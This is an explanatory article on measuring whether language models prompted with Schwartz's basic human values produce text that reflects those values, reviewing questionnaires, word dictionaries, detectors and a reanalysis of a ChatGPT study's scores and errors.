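# Do language models prompted with a human value write text that reflects it?

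## What are basic values, and how are they measured in people?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. A value prompt names, defines or describes a human value, such as security or independence, and tells the model to elaborate on, hold or express it. Researchers write such prompts to fit a chatbot's advice to what a user cares about, or to make a model answer surveys as a particular sort of person would. In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT the prompt "Elaborate on: It is important to him/her to form his/her views ..."

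It can be hard to tell whether a text reflects a value, because a text can express a value in several ways. Suppose the value is security, and a user is wondering whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. The sentence "Some people pick a job for its security" mentions the value. "Security matters more than excitement" endorses it. "Stay until you have a year's savings" recommends an action that serves it, without using the word. "Security is overrated" mentions the value but rejects it.

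Studies differ in what they count as expressing a value. Fischer and colleagues test whether a text mentions a value by counting words, assuming that a word from the value's vocabulary shows that the text invokes it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a second language model as the judge and instructs it to look for the value in a reply's intent, actions or attitudes, not only in phrases like "I value". In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use requests for advice and prompt the model to align its recommendations with chosen values. The start-up reply about savings would pass a test based on what it recommends but could score zero on a word count.

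### Ten values on a circle

Most of this research takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who published his theory of basic human values in 1992. He defines a value as a broad goal that guides a person across many situations and matters more to some people than to others. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives the values from three things that people everywhere have to cope with: their biological needs, the need to coordinate with one another, and the survival of the group. Because these demands are universal, he expects people in every culture to recognise the values. The theory is descriptive, so it does not rank benevolence above power, although people do so to varying degrees.

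The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, so that the last row adjoins the first.

| Value | Goal | Narrower values in the refined version | Higher-order group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | (not split) | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | (not split) | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
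| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | (not split) | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | (not split) | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
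| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

The narrower values come from *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), which splits six of the ten values into thirteen, keeps four whole and adds two new ones, for a total of 19. The first new value, humility, is the recognition of one's own insignificance in the larger scheme of things. It came from questionnaire items that had previously counted towards tradition. The second, face, is the protection of one's public image, and came mostly from power. Humility sits between conservation and self-transcendence on the circle, and face sits between power and security.

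The finer division can matter a good deal. In a survey in Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues describe, people who cared about the stability of society tended to think that immigration does harm, while concern for one's own safety did not predict that view. A single security score would have hidden this difference. Similarly, a prompt that says only "security" doesn't specify which of the two concerns the model should write about.

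The circular arrangement of values is the most consequential part of the theory. Schwartz claims that whenever people act, they feel whether two values are compatible or in conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but violates conformity. Values that one action can serve are adjacent on the circle, conflicting values are opposite each other, and compatibility decreases with distance. Two further contrasts support this order. Hedonism, stimulation and their neighbours concern outcomes for oneself, while tradition and benevolence concern outcomes for others. Some values, such as self-direction and universalism, also express growth, while others, such as security and power, protect the self against threat.

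Schwartz compares the full set of values to a colour circle, because the motives behind them shade into one another. A researcher may divide the circle into two, four, ten or 19 parts, depending on the question. The theory fixes the order of the parts but not the distances between them. This affects how one should grade a model. If a prompt names tradition, the theory would predict some spillover into security, but not into thrills. Fischer and colleagues allow for the predicted spillover in one of their measures.

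### The questionnaire

Schwartz first measured people's values by asking them to rate abstract words such as "equality" or "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with less schooling found this hard, so his later questionnaires describe other people instead. The current version, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 values. For example, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" is a portrait for interpersonal conformity. The sentence about independent views that Fischer and colleagues gave to ChatGPT is a portrait for self-direction in thought.

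Respondents rate how much the person in each portrait is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and researchers average the three ratings for each value. The word "value" never appears, so respondents can answer without having a theory of their own values. The scale deliberately has two labels for unlikeness and four for degrees of likeness, because people tend to see holding values as desirable, so finer distinctions are needed at the upper end.

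Raw averages are hard to compare between people because some rate nearly every portrait 5 or 6, while others reserve high marks for a few. Suppose Ana averages 5 over the whole questionnaire and gives security a 5, while Ben averages 3 and gives security a 4. Ana's raw score is higher, but Ben rates security above his own average, while Ana doesn't. Researchers correct for this by centring, which means subtracting each person's own average from their scores, so Ana gets 0 for security and Ben gets +1. Schwartz's reason for centring is that most decisions trade one value against another, so a value's priority relative to competing values should predict behaviour better than its absolute rating.

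Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, dispute that the average is noise. They argue that a person who rates almost everything high may simply be more guided by values, and that centring discards this information. Centring also changes the correlations, sometimes by a lot. In the research they review, power correlates with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.57 when the ratings are centred and at −0.25 when they are not.

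Centring therefore creates some of the opposition between values, because centred scores add up to zero and a high score on one value must be offset by lower scores on others. But centring alone cannot produce the circle. If people rated 19 values independently and at random, centring would make every pair correlate at about −0.06 (minus one eighteenth), so no value would be closer to one value than to another. Borg and Bardi found that centring does make the maps of values rounder, so anyone who compares a model's answers with human ones has to treat both sets the same way.

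### What human answers have in common

The usual human benchmark comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), who collected PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020, using 32 language versions of the questionnaire.

Different groups tend to rank the values in a similar order. Schwartz and Cieciuch computed each group's average centred score for each value, then took the median across the 49 groups. The two forms of benevolence rank highest, caring at 0.79 and dependability at 0.73, meaning that the typical group rates them about three quarters of a scale point above its own average. Next are self-direction in action (0.60) and in thought (0.58), then universalism–concern (0.50). Tradition (−0.72), power through resources (−1.33) and power through dominance (−1.40) rank lowest. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018) summarises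 an explanation by Schwartz and his colleague Bardi that benevolence gives people an inner motive to cooperate, while power may threaten good relations.

The ends of this ranking are very stable across groups. Even the group at the 75th percentile for dominance scores it at −1.11, far below any score for benevolence in the middle half of groups. Ranking benevolence high and power low is therefore the easy part for a model. In the middle of the ranking, achievement (0.08) and face (0.05) are practically tied, as are universalism–nature (−0.105) and stimulation (−0.110), so a model that swaps either pair has made no meaningful error.

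The other regularity is in the correlations between values, meaning how the importance of one value rises or falls with that of another from person to person. This regularity is independent of the ranking. If every member of a group gave the same 57 answers, the group could match the human ranking perfectly, but there would be no correlations to compute because no answer would vary between people.

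With 19 values there are 171 pairs, too many to take in as a list, so researchers use multidimensional scaling to draw the values as a map. Three values with invented correlations show how it works. Suppose stimulation correlates with self-direction at 0.4 and with tradition at −0.5, and self-direction correlates with tradition at −0.4. If the distance between two values is one minus their correlation, values that rise together lie close. Stimulation and self-direction are then 0.6 apart, and tradition is 1.5 from stimulation and 1.4 from self-direction, so the three form a long, thin triangle.

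The fourth value, benevolence, should lie 1.0 from tradition, 1.1 from self-direction and 1.5 from stimulation, but no point on a flat sheet fits all three distances. The best point that matches the first two is 1.57 from stimulation. The procedure therefore moves all four points to make the total misfit, known as stress, as small as possible. The order around the edge of the map is stimulation, self-direction, benevolence, tradition, which matches the theory.

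Schwartz and Cieciuch did this with the centred scores for all 19 values, pooled over the 49 groups with equal weight. The values fell around the circle in exactly the theorised order. Societal security lies somewhat towards the centre because it correlates more with universalism than the theory predicts. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that both values involve concern for the wider society.

Two maps must be aligned before they can be compared. Only the distances between points carry information, so the same circle may have stimulation at the top for one group and at the left for another, or may be mirrored. Procrustes rotation shifts, turns, flips and resizes one map until matching points lie as close together as possible. If the second group's four points form the same shape as the first group's but are a quarter turn away, the matching points will then almost coincide. If the second group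 instead has benevolence beside stimulation and self-direction next to tradition, gaps will remain that measure a real difference between the two maps.

Schwartz and Cieciuch rotated each group's map towards the pooled one and scored the match on each of the two axes with a congruence coefficient, where 1 means identical and anything above 0.90 counts as a match. All 49 groups matched on the horizontal axis, with a mean coefficient of 0.964. On the vertical axis, 40 groups matched and the mean was 0.930, with Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly below the threshold. The circle therefore holds well in most human groups, but not all, so a model's map that differs slightly from it may be no more unusual than a real population's.

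The benchmark also has weaknesses. Most of the samples were convenience samples, and the data did not meet the statistical conditions for comparing a value's average score between countries. Some values are also measured less reliably than others. Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely answers to the items for one value correlate. It averages 0.70 over the 19 values, but is 0.58 for personal security and only 0.47 for humility, which reached the modest threshold of 0.60 in just four groups. A language model that answers the humility items inconsistently would therefore resemble people in that respect. In about half the groups, achievement and the two forms of power were hard to tell apart without adjusting the statistical model. The instrument is reliable for most of the other values, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Theory of Individual Values in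 the Chinese Population* that its Chinese version measures the 19 values consistently among 9,590 respondents.

### How researchers put a value to a model

Fischer and colleagues use the simplest of the three common forms of value prompt, which is "Elaborate on:" followed by a portrait from the PVQ-RR, a definition of a value or just its name. They kept the wording minimal so that it wouldn't bias the response.

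*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt called a value anchor, which begins "Answer as a person that is" and ends with a short description of a value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The model then fills in the whole PVQ-RR. The descriptions come from a different questionnaire, so the prompt does not simply repeat the items the model is about to rate. The model's answers are numbers, which researchers can centre, rank and map exactly as they do for people.

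In the third form, the model replies to someone in line with the value. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, give the model a dialogue and the instruction "Generate a short response that aligns with the value", followed by the value's name. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a similar but longer prompt, which defines up to two values to favour and can also name values to play down.

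The three forms set different tasks. A model told to elaborate on the importance of being rich can follow the instruction by writing a detached essay on why some people want money, including criticism. The same essay would be a poor answer from someone who is supposed to want to be rich, and it would give no advice to a friend choosing between two jobs.

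## How can values be measured in a text, and how well do word lists do it?

The simplest way to check a text for a value is to count words related to that value. Psychologists drew up word lists for values before chatbots existed, to study people they could not survey, such as past generations or thousands of bloggers. They assumed that people refer more often to what they care about. Someone who cares about security should therefore write "safe" and "danger" more often than someone who doesn't.

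Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008) published an early word list for Schwartz's values in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*. It has three nouns for each of the ten values, such as "security", "safety" and "protection" for security, and "luxury", "pleasure" and "delight" for hedonism. The researchers avoided words with an obvious second meaning, such as "practice", and chose words that tend to occur on the same web pages. For each pair of words, they divided the number of pages with both by the average of the page counts for each word. "Kindness" appeared on 12.2 million pages, "mercy" on 21.8 million and both on 1.56 million, which gives a score of 0.09. "Kindness" and "strength", a power word, scored only 0.03.

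Bardi and colleagues then searched American newspapers from 1900 to 2000 for pages that contained all three words for a value. The values rose and fell together in roughly the pattern found in questionnaire answers. They also rose and fell with behaviour that should express them, such as alcohol consumption for hedonism and military service for power. Requiring three words on one page reduces false matches, but it makes the list almost useless for short texts, because a chatbot can write a whole reply about staying safe without using the word "protection".

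### The Personal Values Dictionary

In 2020, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues published a much longer list in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. They took candidate words from three sources: 3,749 value terms from an earlier map of values, the 271 words used in the items of Schwartz's questionnaires, and the 20,000 most common words in a Google database of web text. At least two experts assigned each word to one of the ten values or rejected it, which left 2,570 words. No word could belong to two values, because a shared word would make the two scores correlate automatically.

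The researchers then tested whether the words the experts had grouped together also occur together in real writing. They took half of each of four collections of English texts: fiction, personal blogs, political blogs, and essays in which 767 people described their values and their past week. They ran a factor analysis, which finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts. A word stayed in the dictionary only if it tended to occur with the other words for its value in at least two of the four collections. This left 1,068 words, which the researchers tested on the other halves and on Facebook updates from about 141,000 people.

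The most demanding test compares an author's word counts with the same author's questionnaire answers. Ponizovskiy and colleagues did this for the essays and for some of the Facebook users. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, repeated it with stories that students in New Zealand wrote about their own lives. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means that the word count does not help predict the author's rating of that value and 1 means that the two rise exactly together.

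| Value | Words in the dictionary | Essays on own values | Facebook updates | Life stories (two studies combined) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | 140 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Stimulation | 120 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Hedonism | 97 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Achievement | 88 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Power | 102 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| Security | 85 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 109 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
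| Conformity | 129 | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Benevolence | 95 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 103 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

These correlations are small. Even the highest, 0.31 for tradition, means that the word count accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between authors' ratings. For security, the count is almost unrelated to the ratings in all three kinds of text. Correlations between word counts and questionnaires are usually about this low, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues regard anything from 0.1 to 0.2 as adequate.

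Some word lists also correlated with a value other than the one they were meant to measure. In the essays, people who used more power words rated self-direction higher (a correlation of 0.19), but not power. Benevolence words correlated slightly more with conformity than with benevolence. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that writing about power is frowned upon, so the people who do it are independent-minded, and that writing about kindness is what others expect.

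The dictionary is better at estimating how a person ranks their values overall, but mostly because people rank them similarly. In the essays, the ranking from the word counts correlated with the ranking from the questionnaire at 0.41 on average. After the researchers removed the profile that everyone shares, the correlation was 0.20 in the essays and 0.10 in the Facebook updates. In an earlier study that they cite, people who judged the values of someone they knew well reached 0.66 on the same measure.

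The life stories show how much a text's topic affects the word counts. In the first study, Fischer and colleagues asked 106 students to describe a positive experience and a great challenge. Achievement words were the second most common, after benevolence words, although the students rated hedonism and universalism above achievement. A story about overcoming a challenge will contain words for success whatever its author values. In a second study, 152 students wrote down seven central memories, and the average correlation was 0.12, up from 0.07 in the first study. It fell to 0.01 when 150 other students made up stories about ambiguous pictures.

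Counts are also less reliable in short texts. The students in the first study wrote 490 words on average, of which about 30 were in the dictionary and only one was a security word. A chance use of "danger" could therefore double a student's security score. The categories also differ in size and how common their words are in English, so equal counts for two values do not imply equal emphasis.

The correlations may be low because the dictionary misjudges what a text is about, or because people don't write about what they value. A study of human writers cannot separate these two causes. The second doesn't matter when testing whether ChatGPT wrote about security after being prompted to, because the test doesn't require inferring what ChatGPT cares about.

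The evidence on whether the dictionary's counts reflect a text's subject is more encouraging. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared them with counts from an established word-counting program, whose categories include religion, family and risk. Tradition words correlated with religion words at 0.79, benevolence words with family words at 0.57, and security words with risk words at 0.32. But two word lists can agree because they share some words or because they produce the same errors.

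### Where counting goes wrong

A word count ignores how the words fit together. "I have never cared about being safe" and "I have always cared about being safe" both contain the security word "safe", so they get the same score. Ponizovskiy and colleagues chose this approach deliberately. They expect a person who values security to write about danger as well as safety, so they count positive and negative words alike.

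They also tried to correct for negation and for words such as "very" and "but" in the essays. The average correlation with the questionnaires fell from 0.16 to 0.14, though the correlations for power, security and conformity rose slightly. The correction may have failed because someone who argues against a value is still preoccupied with it. When a model is prompted with a value, however, it is crucial whether the text supports or rejects that value. A model that should answer as someone who values security has failed if it writes "Safety is overrated", however many security-related words it uses.

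Word lists can also miscount words that have several meanings. The dictionary lists "act" under self-direction, so "The second act drags" would count as a reference to independence. Ponizovskiy and colleagues advise researchers to check the list first for words that would mislead in their own material.

Even a word used in its usual sense can promote an unexpected value. Surveys tend to find that people on the left care somewhat more about self-direction, yet Ponizovskiy and colleagues counted more self-direction words in Republican than in Democratic party manifestos. They point out that individual freedom is a long-held Republican tradition, so an appeal to "liberty" can be an argument for keeping things as they are.

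Word counts also miss a value that appears only in what people do, as in "She checked the locks twice and put half her wages aside". Advice often expresses values through actions in this way, so word lists are poorly suited to it. Their advantages are that anyone can see which words produced a score, and that the same text always gets the same score.

### How far human readers agree

The alternative is to have people read the text. A program cannot match readers who contradict one another, so the readers' agreement limits how well it can be expected to do. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) recruited 66 researchers experienced in studying values to mark value expressions in news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. These readers had an annotation guide, practised on sample sentences and regularly discussed difficult cases.

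The readers still disagreed a good deal. The usual measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.546 for the ten values and 0.486 for the 19 narrower ones, both below the commonly cited threshold of 0.667. Agreement on the ten values ranged from 0.367 to 0.696 between language groups. The calculation covers only passages that two readers had both marked, with at least half the words in common, so it leaves out cases in which one reader saw a value and the other saw none.

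Scharfbillig and colleagues say readers disagree because the task requires interpretation. A sentence about border controls may appeal to the safety of society, obedience to rules, or both. Expertise helps only a little. Earlier research that they cite found alpha about 0.1 higher among experts than among other readers. In their own project, senior experts settled the disagreements afterwards, so the final labels are more consistent than the first readings. Values may also be easier or harder to spot in a chatbot's advice than in political writing.

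### Programs that take the whole sentence into account

A value detector is a program that learns from labelled texts like these. Yeste and Rosso (2026) built detectors with the *ValuesML* sentences in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*. Each detector takes a sentence and calculates a probability for each of the 19 values. During training, it adjusts its internal settings to bring these probabilities closer to the experts' labels. After training, a value counts as present if its probability is above a fixed threshold. Yeste and Rosso tested the detectors on 14,569 sentences from documents not used in training.

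Accuracy would be misleading here because about half the sentences have no value label, and a program that always answered "none" would get all of those right. Yeste and Rosso therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's reports that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Suppose 100 sentences express humility, and a detector reports humility in 50 sentences and is right about 25. Half its reports are correct, but it has found only a quarter of the cases, so its F1 is 0.33. Yeste and Rosso average F1 over the 19 values so that rare values count as much as common ones.

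Giving detectors the surrounding document as well as the sentence raised average F1 by 0.025 for the smaller detector and 0.038 for the larger one. Short definitions and explanations of how neighbouring values differ also helped. Both results fit the difficulty human readers have, since the clue to a value often lies outside the sentence and neighbouring values are hard to tell apart.

These detectors identify only whether a value is present. The *ValuesML* experts had also marked whether a passage presents the value as attained, for example through a policy that protects people, or as constrained, for example through one that puts them at risk. Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels because they were studying only presence. Even the original labels would not show whether a writer endorses a value, since a warning about a threat to safety presents security as constrained but still appeals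 to it.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, do try to measure support and opposition. Their method works in four steps:

1. A program cuts a long text into segments.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewrites each segment as short statements that make sense on their own. "Stay until you have a year's savings" might become "Advises keeping a steady job until savings cover a year".
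3. A second model, which the researchers trained for this purpose, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition.
4. The program averages the scores for each value and leaves out statements that are irrelevant or neutral.

The savings statement, with a 0.90 probability of supporting security and a 0.02 probability of opposing it, scores 0.88. Unlike a word count, this method can give a positive score to advice that never names the value and a negative score to "Security is overrated." Averaging loses some information, though. A long text with one strong statement can score as high as a text with twenty, and a text that supports and opposes security equally scores near zero.

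Ye and colleagues tested the second model on 200 questionnaire items about 50 values that they had kept out of its training. The model correctly judged whether an item was relevant to a value in 90.0% of cases, and whether it supported or opposed the value in 91.5%. A program that always answered "supports" would have scored 73% on the second task, because 146 of the items support their value. The correct answers came from the questionnaires, and questionnaire items are easier to judge than ordinary prose because each is written to express one value clearly. Human readers checked only the rewriting step, and on average they agreed in over 85% of cases that the statements met the researchers' criteria.

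Ye and colleagues also compared their scores with the Personal Values Dictionary on 791 personal blogs, and the two measures hardly agreed. For the four higher-order groups of values, the correlations between matching scores were 0.04, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.09. With 791 blogs, a correlation below about 0.07 is hard to tell from zero. The researchers still take the pattern of positive and negative correlations as support for their method, because it mostly follows the theory. The blogs come from a collection that Ponizovskiy and colleagues used to build the dictionary, so unfamiliar material cannot explain the low correlations. The two methods evidently measure largely different things, and a study's conclusion could depend on which one it uses.

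A model judge, as used in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, is a general language model that needs no special training. The researcher gives it a text, a list of values with definitions, and an instruction to name or rate the values the text expresses. On questionnaire items from Ye and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a value was relevant to an item 79.8% of the time, and whether the item supported or opposed the value 87.5% of the time.

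Yeste and Rosso also tried three general models on the political sentences. Giving the models relevant definitions reliably improved the results, but using a larger model or providing the full document did not. All three models are well behind current ones, so a current model may do better. Researchers would still need to check it against human readers on the kind of text being studied, especially if it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the text, because the two could share misunderstandings.

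### What a score can certify

Suppose a researcher prompts a model to give career advice in line with the value of security, and the advice gets a high security score. The conclusion the researcher can draw depends on how the score measures security.

| Measure | What the high score establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word count | The advice uses many words from the security list | Whether the words have that meaning here, and whether the advice favours security |
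| Value detector | The advice resembles passages that experts labelled as security | Whether it favours security, and whether labels from political texts suit advice |
| Generative psychometrics | The relevant statements taken from the advice support security on balance | How much of the advice concerns security, and whether the statements represent it fairly |
| Model judge | One model, with one set of instructions, found security in the advice | Whether human readers, another model or a second run would agree |

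When a detector or a judge gives a text a low score, it may have missed a value that a reader would notice, or readers themselves might disagree about the text. To tell these cases apart, researchers need several people to label a sample of the model's own replies.

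## Does text written from a value prompt use that value's vocabulary?

A model that follows a value prompt should at least write about that value, and so use words related to it. If a text meant to be about security contains hardly any words for safety, danger or protection, it is probably off topic. Fischer and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT using the Personal Values Dictionary. ChatGPT nearly always used more words from the intended value's list than from any other, but on average these made up only about 42% of the dictionary words in its replies.

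Fischer and colleagues, who posted their paper on 7 April 2023, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. No one appears to have published a replication on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### The experiment

Fischer and colleagues used their "Elaborate on:" prompt with three sets of texts: the 57 portraits in the PVQ-RR, short definitions of the 19 values, and the names of those values.

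The definitions and names served as controls. A portrait is a full sentence whose wording could influence the reply in ways unrelated to the value, while a name contains almost nothing besides the value.

The researchers sent each prompt five times, which produced 285 replies to the portraits, 95 to the definitions and 95 to the names. They used the model's default settings, which allow some randomness, so the five replies to a prompt differ. They limited each reply to 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, and deleted opening sentences such as "As an AI language model...".

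A program then counted every occurrence of the dictionary's words. Fischer and colleagues added up the counts for all replies about the same narrower value, so each total covers 15 replies for the portraits and five for the definitions or names. Their results cover 17 of the 19 values, because the dictionary has no lists for humility and face.

### From word counts to scores

The table shows the counts for two of the values, using the replies to the portraits.

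| Dictionary list | Replies about personal security | Replies about interpersonal conformity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | **205** | 21 |
| Universalism | 111 | 67 |
| Power | 79 | 41 |
| Achievement | 63 | 16 |
| Conformity | 59 | **79** |
| Self-direction | 41 | 50 |
| Benevolence | 36 | 42 |
| Stimulation | 15 | 15 |
| Hedonism | 10 | 19 |
| Tradition | 5 | 2 |
| All lists | 624 | 352 |

A column is a hit if the intended value's words have the highest count among the ten values. Both columns are hits, because security words are the most common in replies about personal security and conformity words are the most common in replies about interpersonal conformity.

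Concept validity measures how much of the value vocabulary belongs to the intended value:

concept validity = words for the intended value ÷ all dictionary words in the same replies

For personal security this is 205 ÷ 624, or 0.33. For interpersonal conformity it is 79 ÷ 352, or 0.22.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the intended value's words with all the others:

signal to noise = words for the intended value ÷ dictionary words for the other nine values

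For personal security, the ratio is 205 ÷ 419, or 0.49. It gives the same information as concept validity on a different scale, and it equals 1 when exactly half the dictionary words belong to the intended value.

Discriminant validity looks at one dictionary list across all the replies. It measures how far a value's words are concentrated in the replies that are supposed to be about that value:

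discriminant validity = a value's words in replies about that value ÷ the same value's words in all replies

To calculate discriminant validity, Fischer and colleagues combine the narrower values into the ten broad ones. The replies about personal and societal security contain 429 of the 730 security words found in all the replies, so discriminant validity for security is 429 ÷ 730, or 0.59. The signal-to-noise ratio is 429 divided by the 301 security words in the other replies, or 1.43.

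The last score, profile match, allows for the spillover into neighbouring values that the theory predicts. Fischer and colleagues wrote down the pattern they expected for each value and correlated it with the actual word counts. The correlation was 0.45 for the replies about personal security. These replies contained 79 words for power, which fits the theory because power is a neighbour of security. The theory would predict fewer words for self-direction (41), which is on the opposite side of the circle, and more for tradition (5), security's other neighbour.

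### What ChatGPT's replies contained

| Score | Portraits | Definitions | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits, out of 17 values | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Mean concept validity | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.426 |
| Mean signal to noise, within a value's replies | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mean profile match, within a value's replies | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Mean discriminant validity | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mean signal to noise, across all replies | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
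| Mean profile match, across all replies | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

For every value, replies to the portrait prompts contained more words for that value than for any other. The definition prompts had one exception, benevolence–caring, where the replies contained more universalism words than benevolence words. The name prompts had three exceptions. Replies to interpersonal conformity contained mostly universalism words, replies to stimulation contained mostly self-direction words, and replies to universalism–concern contained mostly benevolence words.

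Some of these misses are milder than others. Replies to the name "stimulation" used words from the self-direction list most often, but self-direction is next to stimulation on the circle. The overall pattern of words in those replies was also close to what the theory predicts, with a profile match of 0.85, the highest of any value in any set. When the prompt gave just the name "interpersonal conformity", the profile match was only 0.16, so the words in those replies did not follow the pattern the circle predicts.

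Mean concept validity was about the same whether the prompt gave only a value's name or a full sentence. This suggests that the portraits' wording did not produce most of the result. But none of the scores separates words the model introduced from words it repeated from the prompt.

The perfect hit rate for portraits comes from the same counts as their mean concept validity of 0.417. The hit rate looks more impressive because a hit only requires the intended value to have more dictionary words than any of the other nine. Interpersonal conformity was a hit with 22% of the dictionary words, 79 compared with 67 for universalism. In the replies to the portraits, only the two forms of benevolence accounted for more than half of the dictionary words.

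The share can be low even when the replies stay on the subject. The three most common dictionary words in these replies were "lead", "society" and "individual", which count towards power, universalism and self-direction. All three are common in explanatory prose on almost any subject. If a reply about home safety warns that a broken lock can lead to a burglary, "lead" counts as a power word.

The hit rate also doesn't show how often a single reply succeeds. Each total for the portraits combines 15 replies, so a few that repeat "security" many times could make up for others that barely mention it. Replies about personal security averaged about 14 security words and 28 words from other lists, but the paper doesn't report how much these counts varied. It also doesn't report margins of error for the validity scores, so the small differences between the three sets of prompts may be due to chance.

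### How high would the scores be by chance?

Fischer and colleagues compare concept validity with a chance level of 0.10, because there are ten values. But the ten word lists differ in length and in how common their words are, so a text unrelated to values would probably use some lists more than others, and 0.10 would not be the right chance level.

The paper's supplement gives the average frequency of the words in each list on the English-language web. Multiplying this average by the length of the list gives the frequency of the whole list. Self-direction words account for about 17% of all dictionary words on the web, and tradition words for 5%. A score of 0.15 would therefore be below the web average for self-direction but three times the average for tradition.

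Web pages are also a poor baseline for a chatbot's short essays, which have their own style. ChatGPT's replies about the other nine values are a better baseline. If ChatGPT uses security words only because it tends to write that way, they should be about as common in its replies about hedonism or power. The table combines the narrower values into the ten broad ones and compares the replies to the portraits with both baselines.

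| Value | Share of dictionary words on the web | Share in replies about other values | Share in replies about this value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | 17% | 12% | 46% |
| Stimulation | 5% | 6% | 41% |
| Hedonism | 6% | 4% | 39% |
| Achievement | 15% | 8% | 37% |
| Power | 11% | 7% | 40% |
| Security | 8% | 4% | 38% |
| Tradition | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| Conformity | 11% | 6% | 39% |
| Benevolence | 11% | 8% | 55% |
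| Universalism | 11% | 10% | 44% |

This check strongly supports the conclusion that ChatGPT responded to the prompts. Every value's words were much more common in the replies about that value. Their share was almost four times as high for self-direction, nine times for security and about 25 times for tradition. The flat 10% baseline hides these differences. Tradition's words increased the most, even though they have the lowest share in the last column.

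Some hits could occur even if the prompt made no difference. If ChatGPT had written the same kind of essay for every prompt, the same list would have ranked first each time. At most three of the 17 values would then have been hits, because no broad value covers more than three of the narrower ones. The actual numbers were 17, 16 and 14.

The baseline for discriminant validity has to differ by value because some values had more prompts than others. The results split universalism into three narrower values, so it accounts for 45 of the 255 replies to portraits (18%), compared with 15 (6%) for achievement. If the model had ignored the prompts, about 18% of universalism words would still have appeared in replies to universalism prompts, and about 6% of achievement words in replies to achievement prompts.

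Comparing each score with its chance level changes which values look weak. Achievement has the lowest discriminant validity for the portraits, at 0.22, compared with 0.50 for universalism, but achievement's score is 3.7 times its chance level and universalism's is 2.8 times. Self-direction is the weakest relative to chance, with a score of 0.29, or 2.5 times its chance level. Tradition is the strongest, with a score of 0.65, or 11 times its chance level.

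### Errors in the published figures

The paper has two faults that make its numbers less reliable. One is the wrong concept validity for the benevolence–caring definition, the only definition that failed to produce a hit. The replies contained 165 dictionary words, including 62 universalism words and 24 benevolence words. Concept validity should therefore be 24 ÷ 165, or 0.15, but the paper gives 0.38, which is 62 ÷ 165. The calculation seems to have used the count for universalism, which was the highest, instead of the count for benevolence, the intended value.

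For every other definition, the intended value ranked first, so the two counts are the same, and the published scores match the word counts. Correcting the error lowers the mean for the definitions only slightly, from 0.414 to 0.401, but it leaves benevolence–caring with the lowest concept validity of all the portraits and definitions. Benevolence words made up 7% of the dictionary words in the replies to definitions of other values, so the benevolence–caring prompt had only a small effect.

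The other fault is that the supplement omits the word counts for the names. Table S4, which should show them, repeats the counts for the portraits from Table S2. This must be a copying mistake, because the universalism words in Table S4 add up to 1,385, while the main text reports 639 for the names.

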